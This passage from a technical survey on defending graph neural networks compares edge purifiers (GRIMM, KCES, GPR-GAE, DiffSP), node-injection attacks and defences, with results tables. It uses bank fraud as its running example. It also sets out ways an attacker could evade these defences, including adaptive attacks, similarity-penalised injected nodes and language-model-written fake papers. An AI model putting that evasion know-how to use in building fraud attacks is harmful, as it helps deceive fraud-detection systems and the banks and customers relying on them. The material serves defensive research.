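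Liu and colleagues also tested whether detectors built on Cora with a GCN work on other graphs and models. With these detectors, GraphSAGE reached 82.6% on PubMed after Metattack, compared with 74.1% with detectors built on PubMed itself. Such a large improvement from detectors built on a different graph with a different model is strange, and Liu and colleagues don't explain it.

GRIMM's effect on clean accuracy is unclear because the GRIMM paper tabulates results only for the 20% attack. The paper reports that GRIMM adds some edges to clean graphs, claims that this improves accuracy, and puts GRIMM 0.32 points behind ProGNN on clean Polblogs. It calls GRIMM harmless because the method doesn't interfere with the protected model's inner workings, and it tests this by measuring how much training time GRIMM adds.

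None of the attacks in the study was adaptive. An attacker who knew about GRIMM could look for false edges that steer a node smoothly from the start, or target the trusted tenth of the graph.

GRIMM's main limitation for new nodes is that it can't check their edges, because it relies on trajectories recorded during training and a node that arrives afterwards doesn't have one. GRIMM may leave the bank with better weights to apply to new accounts, but the experiments don't measure that benefit separately. Liu and colleagues tested accuracy on the same graph that GRIMM had repaired, so GRIMM could also clean the test nodes' own edges.

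### Scoring edges before training

KCES cleans a graph without training anything. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, start from a measure of how hard a graph is to learn. They average each node's features with those of its neighbours, as a GCN layer does, and scale the result to length 1. For the resulting vectors $\tilde{x}_i$, they compute

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^\top \tilde{x}_j\left(\pi - \arccos(\tilde{x}_i^\top \tilde{x}_j)\right)}{2\pi}, \qquad \text{GKC} = \frac{2}{N}\, y^\top H^{-1} y$$

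$H_{ij}$ measures how similarly the network treats nodes $i$ and $j$, $N$ is the number of nodes, and $y$ holds a pseudo-label for each node. The pseudo-labels come from K-means, a standard method that groups nodes without using class labels. Graph kernel complexity (GKC) is low when nodes that the network treats similarly have the same label, and high when their labels differ.

An example with two nodes shows this. If the inner product of their vectors is 0, then $H_{12} = 0$ and the complexity is 4 whatever their labels. Adding an edge that raises the inner product to 0.8 makes $H_{12} = 0.318$. The complexity then falls to 2.4 if the labels agree and rises to 11.0 if they disagree.

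The score of an edge is the size of the change in complexity when that edge is removed:

$$\text{KC}(i,j) = \left|\text{GKC}(G) - \text{GKC}(G \text{ without } (i,j))\right|$$

KCES scores every edge and deletes a fixed share of them, starting with the highest scores. In the example, KCES would correctly delete the edge between nodes with different labels first, because it scores 7.0 and the edge between nodes with the same label scores 1.6.

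However, the score ignores the direction of the change. The edge between nodes with the same label made the graph easier to learn but still gets a positive score. If a graph contains few false edges, KCES will go on to delete the genuine edges that help most. Keeping the sign of the change in the score would avoid this.

The theory doesn't justify the deletions either. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected error of a two-layer network is at most about $\sqrt{\text{GKC}}$. When edge $(i,j)$ is removed, their upper bound becomes about $\sqrt{\text{GKC}} + \sqrt{\text{KC}(i,j)}$. This bound is higher for edges with higher scores, so if anything it favors keeping those edges.

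The method nevertheless did well in the paper's experiments, which used Metattack to change 25% of the edges before training, then cleaned the graph and trained a GCN on the result.

| Graph | GCN, clean | KCES, clean | GCN, attacked | Jaccard-GCN, attacked | KCES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7% | 84.0% | 53.1% | 75.3% | 83.0% |
| Citeseer | 72.5% | 73.0% | 57.6% | 70.1% | 71.9% |
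| PubMed | 85.7% | 86.2% | 46.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Flickr | 56.2% | 76.3% | 36.9% | 74.9% | 76.6% |

KCES doesn't lower clean accuracy on any of these graphs, and on Cora it recovers almost all the accuracy lost to the attack. On PubMed and Flickr, it does slightly better after the attack than before, which suggests that the edges weren't contributing much. On Flickr, a large graph, the Jaccard filter also raises clean accuracy by 18 points, so deleting edges seems to help there almost regardless of how they are chosen.

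The share of edges to delete is hard to choose in practice. Jia and colleagues tried shares from 5% to 95% on graphs attacked by Metattack, and used the results to choose 25% for Cora and 75% for PubMed in another experiment. A defender doesn't know how many edges are false and can't choose the share by measuring accuracy on an attacked test set.

The attacks weren't adaptive. An attacker who knew about KCES could run K-means and link the target to nodes in the target's group that belong to another class. KCES would treat these edges as harmless.

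Unlike GRIMM, KCES could check the edges of a new node, because its score needs only a graph and its pseudo-labels. The defender would add the node, recompute the pseudo-labels and scores, and leave the classifier unchanged. The main experiments don't test this, because the graph is attacked and cleaned before training and no nodes are added afterwards.

### A purifier that trains without labels

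Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, keep the classifier unchanged and train a separate model, GPR-GAE, to repair its input graphs. They argue that adversarial training gives one model two conflicting tasks, classifying nodes in normal surroundings and classifying nodes whose surroundings an attacker has changed. If the training attacks are too strong, the changed surroundings no longer help identify a node's class, and the model gets worse on clean graphs. Defenders therefore train on weak attacks, which leaves the model unprepared for strong ones. A purifier can train on heavily damaged graphs because it never predicts a class.

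GPR-GAE is a graph autoencoder, a model that turns each node into a vector and then predicts from the vectors which nodes are linked. Ordinary graph autoencoders average neighbours, which is a problem for this task. Suppose the partners and businesses in the five-number example have no links except to the suspicious account. After one round of averaging, the account is at −0.6, each partner is still at 1 and each business is at −1. The account is much closer to the businesses than to its partners, so an autoencoder that links similar nodes would predict the false edges and not the genuine ones.

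GPR-GAE avoids this by keeping several descriptions of each node side by side. Each comes from a polynomial like the one in GPRGNN, here with up to seven steps:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\, \hat{A}^m X W_n, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, this time without self-links, and $W_n$ is a matrix of learned weights. $H_0$ describes the node by its own features only, so the false neighbours can't affect it. The other seven descriptions mix in nodes at increasing distances, and their coefficients can be negative. For example, one description might emphasise nodes two steps away and subtract the node itself.

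The model concatenates the eight descriptions of node $i$ into one vector $h_i$. To score an edge, it concatenates the vectors of both ends and passes them through a small network with an output between 0 and 1. Since the order of the two ends could affect the result, it averages both orders:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{S_{i \to j} + S_{j \to i}}{2}$$

As in a GCN, the size of GPR-GAE's learned matrices doesn't depend on the number of nodes, so the model can score the edges of nodes that weren't in its training data.

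Training needs no class labels, because the defender damages the clean training graph and knows which edges are false. Take a graph with 1,000 edges. In each training round, the procedure adds 1,500 random false edges, then hides a fifth of the genuine edges and a fifth of the false ones. That leaves 800 genuine edges and 1,200 false ones visible. It gives each of these a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest. GPR-GAE reads this graph and scores all 2,500 edges, including the hidden ones. The loss to minimise is

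$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j) \in E} \log(1 - S_{ij}) + \frac{1}{|E_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{(i,j) \in E_{\text{false}}} \log S_{ij} + \frac{\delta}{|E_{\text{all}}|}\sum_{(i,j) \in E_{\text{all}}} \left(S_{i \to j} - S_{j \to i}\right)^2$$

The first term pushes the scores of genuine edges towards 1, and the second pushes those of false edges towards 0. The third, with $\delta = 0.2$, discourages scores that depend on the order of the nodes. (As printed, the first two terms can fall without limit. The usual cross-entropy loss, with $-\log S_{ij}$ for genuine edges and $-\log(1 - S_{ij})$ for false ones, has the same aim and may be what Lee and Park used.)

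### Repair in several passes

When a graph comes in for classification, GPR-GAE scores its edges and moves their weights towards the scores, then reads the reweighted graph and scores it again:

$$A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + \alpha\left(S^{(t)} - A^{(t)}\right)$$

Lee and Park set $\alpha = 1$, so each pass replaces the weights with the new scores. The process stops after five passes, or earlier if the weights change by at most a thousandth. The classifier then runs on the graph with these fractional weights.

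Suppose the first pass gives the suspicious account's genuine links a weight of 0.9 and its false links 0.3. The weighted average of the scores rises from −0.6 to 0.29. The businesses now have less influence on the average, so the second pass can more easily distinguish the false links from the genuine ones. If it lowers the weight of the false links to 0.1, the average becomes 0.73.

Lee and Park's complexity calculation counts only the edges present in the graph, which suggests that GPR-GAE weakens suspicious edges but doesn't restore ones the attacker deleted.

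They also prove that the repeated repair converges. The proof assumes that the purifier is a contraction, meaning that one pass brings any two versions of a graph closer together by at least a fixed factor. To check this assumption, they added random edges to test graphs and compared 100 pairs of damaged versions per graph. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two versions after a pass by the distance before it. The largest ratio for each graph ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 across the six graphs.

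The theorem guarantees that the process reaches a stable graph, but not necessarily the clean one. The assumption also can't hold for every attack. If it did, all attacked versions of a graph would end up at the same repaired graph. With the factor of 0.4 measured on Cora, five passes would shrink any difference between them to about 1% of its original size, and attacks would do almost no damage. Real attacks do considerably more, so random edges are evidently easier to remove than well-chosen ones.

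### GPR-GAE against adversarial training

The main experiments follow the protocol of Gosch and colleagues, with validation and test nodes withheld from training. The attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker knows both the classifier and the purifier and follows the gradient through both. The table shows accuracy on new Cora nodes under PR-BCD, which limits only the total number of changes. The adversarially trained models also used self-training and were trained against PR-BCD attacks with a budget of 20%.

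| Model on Cora | Clean | 10% budget | 25% budget | 50% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 79.4% | 60.1% | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 80.3% | 64.0% | 51.7% | 34.6% |
| GCN, ordinary, with GPR-GAE | 79.4% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 61.3% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 81.4% | 63.0% | 49.4% | 33.1% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary, with GPR-GAE | 81.6% | 77.0% | 70.6% | 64.2% |

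The GPR-GAE purifier beats adversarial training at every budget, and its lead for GPRGNN grows from 9 points to almost 16. A plain GCN with the purifier also beats the adversarially trained GPRGNN. This helps a defender who wants to keep an existing model, because the choice of classifier matters much less once the purifier is in place. Graph attention networks, which are very fragile on their own, kept 59.9% at the 50% budget with the purifier, compared with 39.0% after adversarial training.

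LR-BCD, which also limits the changes around each node, does less damage.

| Model on Cora, under LR-BCD | 10% budget | 25% budget | 50% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 65.6% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained on PR-BCD | 73.2% | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary, with GPR-GAE | 77.4% | 76.4% | 75.6% |

The four-point lead at the 10% budget is within the spread between runs, but the leads at higher budgets are clearer. The purified model loses less than two points when the budget increases fivefold.

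The repair has little effect on accuracy on clean Cora, with changes ranging from +0.2 to −0.9 points depending on the classifier. Adversarial training on PR-BCD lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy by 1.6 points compared with self-training alone.

Lee and Park's adversarially trained GPRGNN may have been too weak a baseline. Gosch and colleagues' version reached 66.3% on Cora under PR-BCD at a 25% budget, five points more than Lee and Park's. GPR-GAE's 70.6% is still higher, but only by about four points on a small test set, and the splits may differ. Its advantage at moderate budgets is therefore probably real but smaller than the gap in the table.

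A weak attack on the purifier could also explain part of the lead. To avoid this, Lee and Park tried eight attack losses and three block sizes. They found that a different loss worked better against GPR-GAE than against the other models, so they used it. But their attack still relies on gradients that pass through up to five rounds of repair. If the purifier gives a false edge a weight close to zero, the gradient for that edge may almost vanish, much as it did with GNNGuard's cut-off. Mujkanovic and colleagues got past such obstacles by redesigning the attack for each defence. Someone could do the same here by finding false edges that GPR-GAE scores highly, then choosing the most harmful ones.

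### Weaker results on the large graph

Lee and Park tested the other purifiers with attacks transferred from an undefended GCN, because these purifiers' hard cut-offs block gradients. One of them, GOOD-AT, trains 20 small networks to recognise edges added by an attack, and deletes any edge that at least one network flags. All the purifiers in this table sit in front of a GCN, and the attack is PR-BCD.

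| Model | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, 50% budget | PubMed, clean | PubMed, 50% budget | arXiv graph, clean | arXiv graph, 50% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5% | 25.3% | 75.1% | 24.1% | 70.8% | 33.1% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8% | 40.6% | 74.3% | 36.0% | 67.6% | 35.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 66.7% | 46.7% | 70.7% | 61.4% | out of memory | out of memory |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% | 68.9% | out of memory | out of memory |
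| GPR-GAE | 71.2% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 72.0% | 69.1% | 42.3% |

On Citeseer and PubMed, GPR-GAE preserves most of the GCN's accuracy under attack and lowers accuracy on clean graphs by at most 0.3 points. On the graph of arXiv papers, where the test nodes are later papers, it lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and helps much less against attacks. At an attack budget of 25%, accuracy is 49.2% with GPR-GAE and 43.1% with the GCN alone, so the attack still lowers accuracy by 20 points with the purifier in place. This was a transferred attack, and an attacker who knew about the purifier could probably do more damage. Adversarial training also gave its weakest results on this graph.

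Lee and Park didn't run an adaptive attack there because computing gradients through the purifier takes too much memory. They suggest this memory requirement could count as an advantage of their method, but it doesn't stop an attacker who wants to fool the model about one account, since he can restrict the computation to edges around that account.

Two of GPR-GAE's design choices mattered especially in tests on Citeseer. When Lee and Park replaced the polynomials with an ordinary two-layer GCN, the purifier did badly under attack, as the averaging example would suggest. Replacing the repeated repair with a single pass and a cut-off raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy under attack.

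GPR-GAE is trained on the assumption that the edges in the training graph are correct, so poisoned edges would make it more likely to accept similar ones later. A defender who suspects poisoning would have to clean the training graph first, perhaps with KCES. GPR-GAE also scores edges partly by the features of the nodes they connect, so a new account with a false profile might lose its genuine links, as happens with GNNGuard. Lee and Park tested only changes to edges, not false features.

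### Repair with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to generate data by removing noise, as many image generators do. It is unrelated to the PageRank diffusion in Soft-Median-GDC. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, use a diffusion model to repair graphs attacked after training. Their method, DiffSP, adds noise to the attacked graph until it hides the false edges. A network trained on clean graphs then removes the noise step by step, ideally rebuilding only the genuine edges. They call this "prior-free" because it doesn't assume that linked nodes are alike or that the graph has a low rank.

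The noise acts on each pair of nodes separately. With probability $\bar{\alpha}$, a pair stays as it is. Otherwise, DiffSP redraws it at random, with a chance of a link equal to the share of linked pairs in the graph. On Cora, that share is about 0.15%. At $\bar{\alpha} = 0.5$, about half of all edges, both genuine and false, would disappear, and about 2,700 random ones would appear.

So much uniform noise would destroy a great deal of useful structure. DiffSP therefore aims more of it at suspicious edges, which it finds with a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the distances from a node to its $k$ nearest nodes, measured between their representations in the classifier's last hidden layer. The estimate for the node is

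$$\Gamma = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

A node whose four nearest nodes are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets a value of 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the value is 8.5. The second node has no close neighbours, only several that are almost equally far away, and Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that an attack has pushed it away from the normal data. They score how suspicious a pair of nodes is by multiplying the two nodes' values.

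A network that had to remove a different kind of noise from each edge would be hard to train, especially without examples of attacked graphs. Luo and colleagues show that adding more noise to an edge is equivalent to running the ordinary noise process on it for longer. DiffSP can therefore use one standard diffusion model and vary only the time step from which it starts to rebuild each edge.

The measure has two weaknesses for new nodes. An honest account that resembles no existing customer would also get a high value and lose more of its links to noise. The distances also come from the classifier, which the attacker is trying to mislead. Lee and Park trained their purifier separately from the classifier partly to avoid this kind of dependence.

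A diffusion model can also produce a plausible but incorrect graph, for example by linking a new account to a typical set of partners instead of its actual ones. DiffSP is designed to prevent this by favouring steps that preserve as much information as possible from one stage of the rebuilding to the next.

Luo and colleagues report that DiffSP is more robust than other methods on nine datasets and against nine types of evasion attack. For node classification, such results are evidence about new nodes only if the diffusion model was trained without the test nodes. Otherwise, it could rebuild their clean edges from memory. The random draws also make gradients noisy, so a convincing adaptive attack would have to average over many repairs of the same graph. Accuracy on clean graphs is equally important, because DiffSP adds noise even to graphs that nobody has attacked.

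A purifier used on a different bank's graph would have to detect false edges among unfamiliar customers. ProGAP, a method from August 2026, is designed for this kind of transfer between domains. GPR-GAE's learned coefficients differ clearly from one graph to the next, which suggests that such transfer will be difficult.

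## What if the new nodes are themselves the attack?

The purifiers described so far look for false edges around honest nodes. But a bank that classifies every new account also has to classify those that a fraudster opened only to mislead its model. In such an injection attack, the attacker connects false nodes to real ones, for example by making small payments to real accounts or citing real papers in invented ones.

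Similarity filters stop simple injection attacks almost completely, but they fail once the attacker makes the injected nodes resemble their targets. Robust averaging and adversarial training on injected nodes have worked better so far. But those tests used attacks prepared on other models, so the results probably overstate how well the defences work.

### Why attackers create nodes

Changing the existing graph takes access that most attackers lack. A fraudster can't delete a payment between two strangers or rewrite someone else's profile. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that large changes to an existing graph can easily trigger alarms. Opening an account needs nobody's permission, and often linking it to a target doesn't either, because a payment or a citation creates an edge without the other side's consent. (A friend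 request is different, since the target has to accept it.)

In matrix form, the attacker leaves the old adjacency matrix $A$ and the old features $X$ as they are and adds rows and columns:

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^\top & O \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{inj}} \end{bmatrix}$$

$B$ holds the links between old and injected nodes, $O$ the links among the injected nodes, and $X_{\text{inj}}$ their features. The attacker's budget usually limits how many nodes can be injected, how many links each can have, and the range of their features.

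An attacker who can freely choose a new node's features can achieve more with each link. In the five-number example, the owner of the suspicious account needed links to two respectable businesses with scores of −3. If scores in the graph run from −5 to 5, he needs only one link to a new account that he creates with a score of −5, because the average becomes (1 + 1 + 1 − 5) / 4 = −0.5.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a GCN without non-linear functions, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best attack on existing edges and features, with an equal or smaller budget. The proof replaces each false edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ with a new node linked to both, whose features have the same effect on $u$. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more harm. However,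 the budgets aren't quite comparable, because the theorem counts an injected node as one change even though it adds two edges.

### A benchmark with unseen test nodes

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* points out a flaw in the injection contest of the 2020 KDD Cup. The test nodes were available during training, so a defender could memorise the honest nodes and recognise everything else as injected, much as it could with a stored copy of the clean graph. This doesn't work if honest nodes also arrive after training, because a node the defender hasn't seen before may then be honest.

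The 2021 benchmark therefore trains every model on trusted data that excludes the validation and test nodes. The attacker sees the whole graph except the test labels but doesn't know the model or its defence. He prepares the attack on an undefended GCN and transfers it to the target model. The table lists the five graphs and the limits for an attack on the whole test set.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Injected nodes | Links per injected node |
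|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 2,680 | 5,148 | 60 | 20 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 3,191 | 4,172 | 90 | 20 |
| Flickr (images) | 89,250 | 449,878 | 600 | 100 |
| Reddit (posts) | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Aminer (papers) | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 1,500 | 100 |

These limits are less strict than they seem from the node counts. On Cora, 60 nodes with 20 links each add 1,200 edges, equal to 23% of the edges already in the graph.

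The benchmark also sorts test nodes by their number of links. It leaves out the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, divides the rest into three groups, and draws a tenth of all nodes from each group for testing. Cora's low-degree test nodes have 1.5 links on average, and the attack budget for them allows about 1.5 false links per node. New accounts at a bank would mostly be in this group.

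### Layer normalisation and training on injected nodes

Two general techniques did better in the benchmark than defences designed for graphs. The first is layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector $h$ using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its own entries:

$$\text{LN}(h) = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a node's features from each feature and divides by their standard deviation. The full version also has a learned scale and shift. The benchmark applies it to the input features and after every layer except the last. Suppose a genuine neighbour has the features (0.3, −0.1) and an injected one has (−0.9, 0.9). The injected vector is about four times as long, so it has far more influence on an average. After normalisation the two become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have equal influence. The injected node still shifts the average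 in the wrong direction, so the attacker can compensate by adding more nodes. Because the calculation uses only the node's own features, it works for any new node.

The second technique is adversarial training with injected nodes. Each training round adds malicious nodes to the training graph instead of changing edges, then adjusts the features of those nodes with a few gradient steps.

The table shows accuracy on Aminer under TDGIA, which places its nodes around targets that are easy to influence, typically those with few links.

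| Model on Aminer | All test nodes, clean | All test nodes, attacked | Low-degree nodes, clean | Low-degree nodes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 68.0% | 56.6% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| The same with layer normalisation | 68.5% | 59.7% | 60.8% | 43.9% |
| The same with adversarial training | 67.9% | 67.7% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| GCN with layer normalisation | 66.2% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
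| RGCN | 65.9% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| RGCN with adversarial training | 65.8% | 63.6% | 58.1% | 56.8% |

The adversarially trained attention network loses almost no accuracy, whether under attack or on clean data. Under attack, an undefended one loses 17 points on low-degree nodes but less than one point on high-degree nodes (from 75.8% to 75.0%).

Adversarial training helped some architectures less than others. TAGCN, a relative of the GCN that learns filters over several distances, fell from 67.1% to 57.2% with adversarial training, though its results varied by five points between runs. With layer normalisation alone, it kept 59.1%.

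The near-perfect result may also overstate how well the defence works, for two reasons. First, the attack was generated using an undefended GCN and wasn't optimised against the trained model. Second, the defender trained against up to 500 injected nodes with 100 links each, the same limits the attacker had for each of the three test groups. A real bank wouldn't know the attacker's limits. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* warns that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, although its tests give the attacker no knowledge of the defence.

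With the GNNGuard filter placed in front of an attention network, accuracy on the full Cora test set was the same, 65.67%, without any attack and under all five attacks. The model was probably not using the edges, as happened with GNNGuard on Chameleon. The cause seems to be the threshold or the implementation rather than filtering in general, because Chen and colleagues' best similarity filter reached 85.7% on the same version of Cora.

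### Injected nodes that resemble their targets

An attacker who only wants to raise the model's loss tends to create strange nodes. Chen and colleagues show that, in the simplified setting of their theorem, every gradient step on an injected node's features makes it less similar to its target, or at best no more similar. They measure how well a node fits its surroundings by the cosine similarity between its own features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

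$$h_u = \text{sim}\left(\sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}} X_j,\; X_u\right)$$

Unconstrained injection produces many nodes whose $h_u$ values rarely occur in the clean graph, so a filter like GNNGuard can remove their edges with a mild threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that such a filter makes injection less harmful than the edge changes it imitates. Their experiments are better evidence than the proof, which assumes that a node's features encode its class exactly, in which case a classifier wouldn't need the graph.

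Their remedy for the attacker is a penalty on strangeness, which they call the harmonious adversarial objective. The attacker now maximises

$$\ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_\theta(\mathcal{G}')\right) + \frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{inj}}} h_u$$

where $V_{\text{inj}}$ is the set of injected nodes and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity matters. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the old attack.

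For example, suppose each account has two features, and the model adds the feature vectors of an account and its neighbours. The larger entry of the total determines the predicted class. The target and its two neighbours all have the features (1, 0), so the total is (3, 0) and the predicted class is the first. The attacker may use any feature values from −5 to 5.

Without the penalty, the attacker injects one node with features (−5, 5). The total becomes (−2, 5), which wrongly gives the second class, but the node's cosine similarity to the target is −0.71, so a filter that removes links with negative similarity removes this one. With the penalty, the attacker chooses (0.5, 5). The similarity is now 0.10, so the filter keeps the link, and the total of (3.5, 5) still gives the wrong class.

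If the defender raises the threshold to 0.5, the attacker has to use a vector like (2.9, 5) and needs two such nodes instead of one. A threshold that high would also cut many genuine links. Limiting the length of the vectors works better here. If the model first rescales every vector to length 1, which has a similar effect to layer normalisation, the attacker needs four nodes at the low threshold and nine at the high one. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a filter based on it alone lets the attacker use very long vectors.

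### How much protection the filters lose

Chen and colleagues tested 38 defence models on six graphs. They withheld the test nodes from training and prepared the attacks on a three-layer GCN. They grouped the defences and reported the best accuracy in each group. The "combined" group adds layer normalisation and FLAG, an efficient form of adversarial training that perturbs node features. The table shows results for TDGIA with and without the similarity penalty. The Computers graph links products that customers buy together.

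| Graph | Best filter, clean | Best filter, TDGIA | Best filter, TDGIA with penalty | Best combined defence, TDGIA with penalty | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 79.5% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 90.4% | 84.1% |
| arXiv graph | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 63.6% | 52.5% |

The best filter loses at most about six points without the penalty, but with it the best filter does worse than an MLP on all four graphs, so a defender would have done better to discard the edges. Even when the attacker linked the injected nodes at random and optimised only their features, the best filter on Cora fell to 52.6%.

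The combined defences hold up much better, as the example with rescaled vectors suggests. But these are the best scores from each group, chosen after the attack, and a defender has to choose one model before it. Other attacks with the penalty did more damage, lowering the best combined defence to 75.3% on Cora and 84.6% on Computers, which is about the level of the MLP there.

Attacks aimed at selected nodes did even more damage on Aminer. The best combined defence fell from 67.0% on clean data to 28.9%, below the MLP's 32.8%. Adversarial training did well on Aminer in the benchmark, but those attacks had to spread their budget over almost 200,000 test nodes. The difference suggests that a fraudster targeting only a few accounts is much more dangerous than the benchmark's average accuracy implies.

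An injected node that must resemble its target does less damage to an undefended model. This loss is small overall, and averaged over all the tested models, the penalty for dissimilarity made the attack with random placement stronger, lowering accuracy on Cora from 61.1% to 56.6%. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) proposes an attack meant to avoid the trade-off. Instead of using a surrogate model, it queries the target model repeatedly, adjusts the injected features after each response, and chooses links based on the target node's neighbours. A bank gives an attacker similar feedback whenever it blocks one test account and leaves another open.

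An attacker can also skip the optimisation and use genuine accounts. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested this on a related task, classifying whole graphs, by linking real users from other graphs to the graph under attack. In the attacked test graphs the study checked, similarity scores were no lower than those already present in the training graphs, so a check for unusual dissimilarity would have missed the attacks. A fraudster who buys or borrows real accounts would have the same advantage.

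### When the injected node needs a text

Most injection attacks choose each new node's features as a list of numbers, which may not correspond to any actual paper or profile. On a graph whose nodes carry text, the attacker has to publish something readable. *Intruding with Words* (2024) introduced attacks that inject text written by language models.

Lei and colleagues ran one of these attacks in their 2025 comparison, with the test nodes withheld from training. The attack first chooses which words an injected paper should contain, using gradients from a model that reads word counts. Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, then writes the paper's text from a restricted vocabulary. On Cora, they injected 60 papers with 17 links each, adding about as many edges as they changed in their 20% edge attack. They also doubled the budget, because a changed edge affects two existing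 nodes while a link from an injected node affects only one.

| Model | Cora, word counts, 20% | Cora, word counts, 40% | Cora, RoBERTa, 40% | PubMed, RoBERTa, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.3% | 47.9% | 85.0% | 79.1% |
| Elastic GNN | 60.0% | 46.2% | 83.6% | 80.5% |
| GNNGuard | 67.6% | 61.3% | 83.8% | 90.2% |
| RGCN | 78.9% | 75.0% | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 80.9% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 91.0% |
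| RUNG | 79.5% | 79.8% | 84.2% | 91.1% |

On Cora, the choice of text encoder matters more than the choice of defence. Replacing word counts with RoBERTa vectors raised the GCN's accuracy at the higher budget by 37 points, to within three points of its clean accuracy. With the same vectors, false edges between existing papers did far more damage, lowering the GCN's accuracy to 73.3% at the 20% budget.

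Lei and colleagues conclude that the attack is overfitted to word counts. This makes the RoBERTa results weak evidence of safety. Text worded to fool one encoder may not fool another, and an attacker who optimised texts against RoBERTa, or asked a language model for convincing papers on the wrong topic, might do better. Keeping the encoder secret gives some protection, but only until the attacker guesses which one it is.

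Language models that classify nodes directly were less steady. One that reads a paper together with up to six neighbours scored 79.9% on Cora at the 20% budget and 77.8% at 40%, compared with about 82% under the edge attack. This may be partly because it takes the neighbours with the most links first. An injected paper with 17 links has about four times as many as the average paper in Cora, so the false texts are likely to be among the first it reads. Choosing neighbours at random instead would be easy to test. Lei and colleagues' tables for this attack don't include SFT-auto, the model they built to detect altered texts.

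### Which edge defences carry over

Soft-Median-GDC and RUNG transfer best in these tests. With word counts as features, they kept about 80% accuracy on Cora at both budgets, while GNNGuard fell to 61.3%. The median is still weak at nodes with few links, and injection makes this easier to exploit because the attacker can open as many accounts as he likes. At a new account with one genuine partner, two false neighbours are enough for a tie.

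Elastic GNN gives no protection here, and it gave little against changed edges. RGCN does well on Cora but is 3.6 points worse than a plain GCN on PubMed with RoBERTa vectors. GNNGuard's good score on PubMed is probably due largely to the dataset, where a paper's own text is almost enough to classify it and cutting links barely reduces accuracy.

Methods that depend on the training graph have more trouble. Chen and colleagues left ProGNN out of their tests because it couldn't be adapted to unseen test nodes. GRIMM has no training trajectory for an injected node.

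Gosch and colleagues' adversarial training and the GPR-GAE purifier can both run on a graph with injected nodes, but their main tests cover only changes to edges. GPR-GAE learned to recognise false links between real nodes that also have genuine links. An injected node may have no genuine links at all, and the attacker may have chosen its features to match its targets. An obvious next experiment would be to add injected nodes to the training of either method, as the 2021 benchmark did for simpler models.

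All of these results concern nodes injected after training. If the malicious accounts were already open when the bank trained its model, the attack is a poisoning attack, and *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) offers a formally guaranteed defence against such attacks. For injection after training, the newest work proposes attacks, and no comparable new defence seems to have appeared in 2026.

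## What can be guaranteed for a node that arrives after training?

Every robustness figure so far was measured against a particular attack, and a stronger attack could lower it. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the model's prediction for a given node. A defender can compute one for a node that joined after training, but it usually covers changes to only a few edges, and it doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Some of the highest certified scores come from models that seem to make little use of the graph.

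### Voting over damaged copies

The usual method is randomised smoothing, which Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, were the first to apply to graph neural networks. It works with any existing classifier $f$:

1. Make a copy of the graph and damage it at random. Delete each edge with probability $p_-$, and add an edge between each unlinked pair of nodes with probability $p_+$.
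2. Run $f$ on the copy and record the class it gives the node in question.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and predict the class that comes up most often.
4. Use the counts to calculate a lower bound $p$ on the winning class's true share of the vote, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%.
5. Work out how many edge changes it would take to bring that share down to a half.

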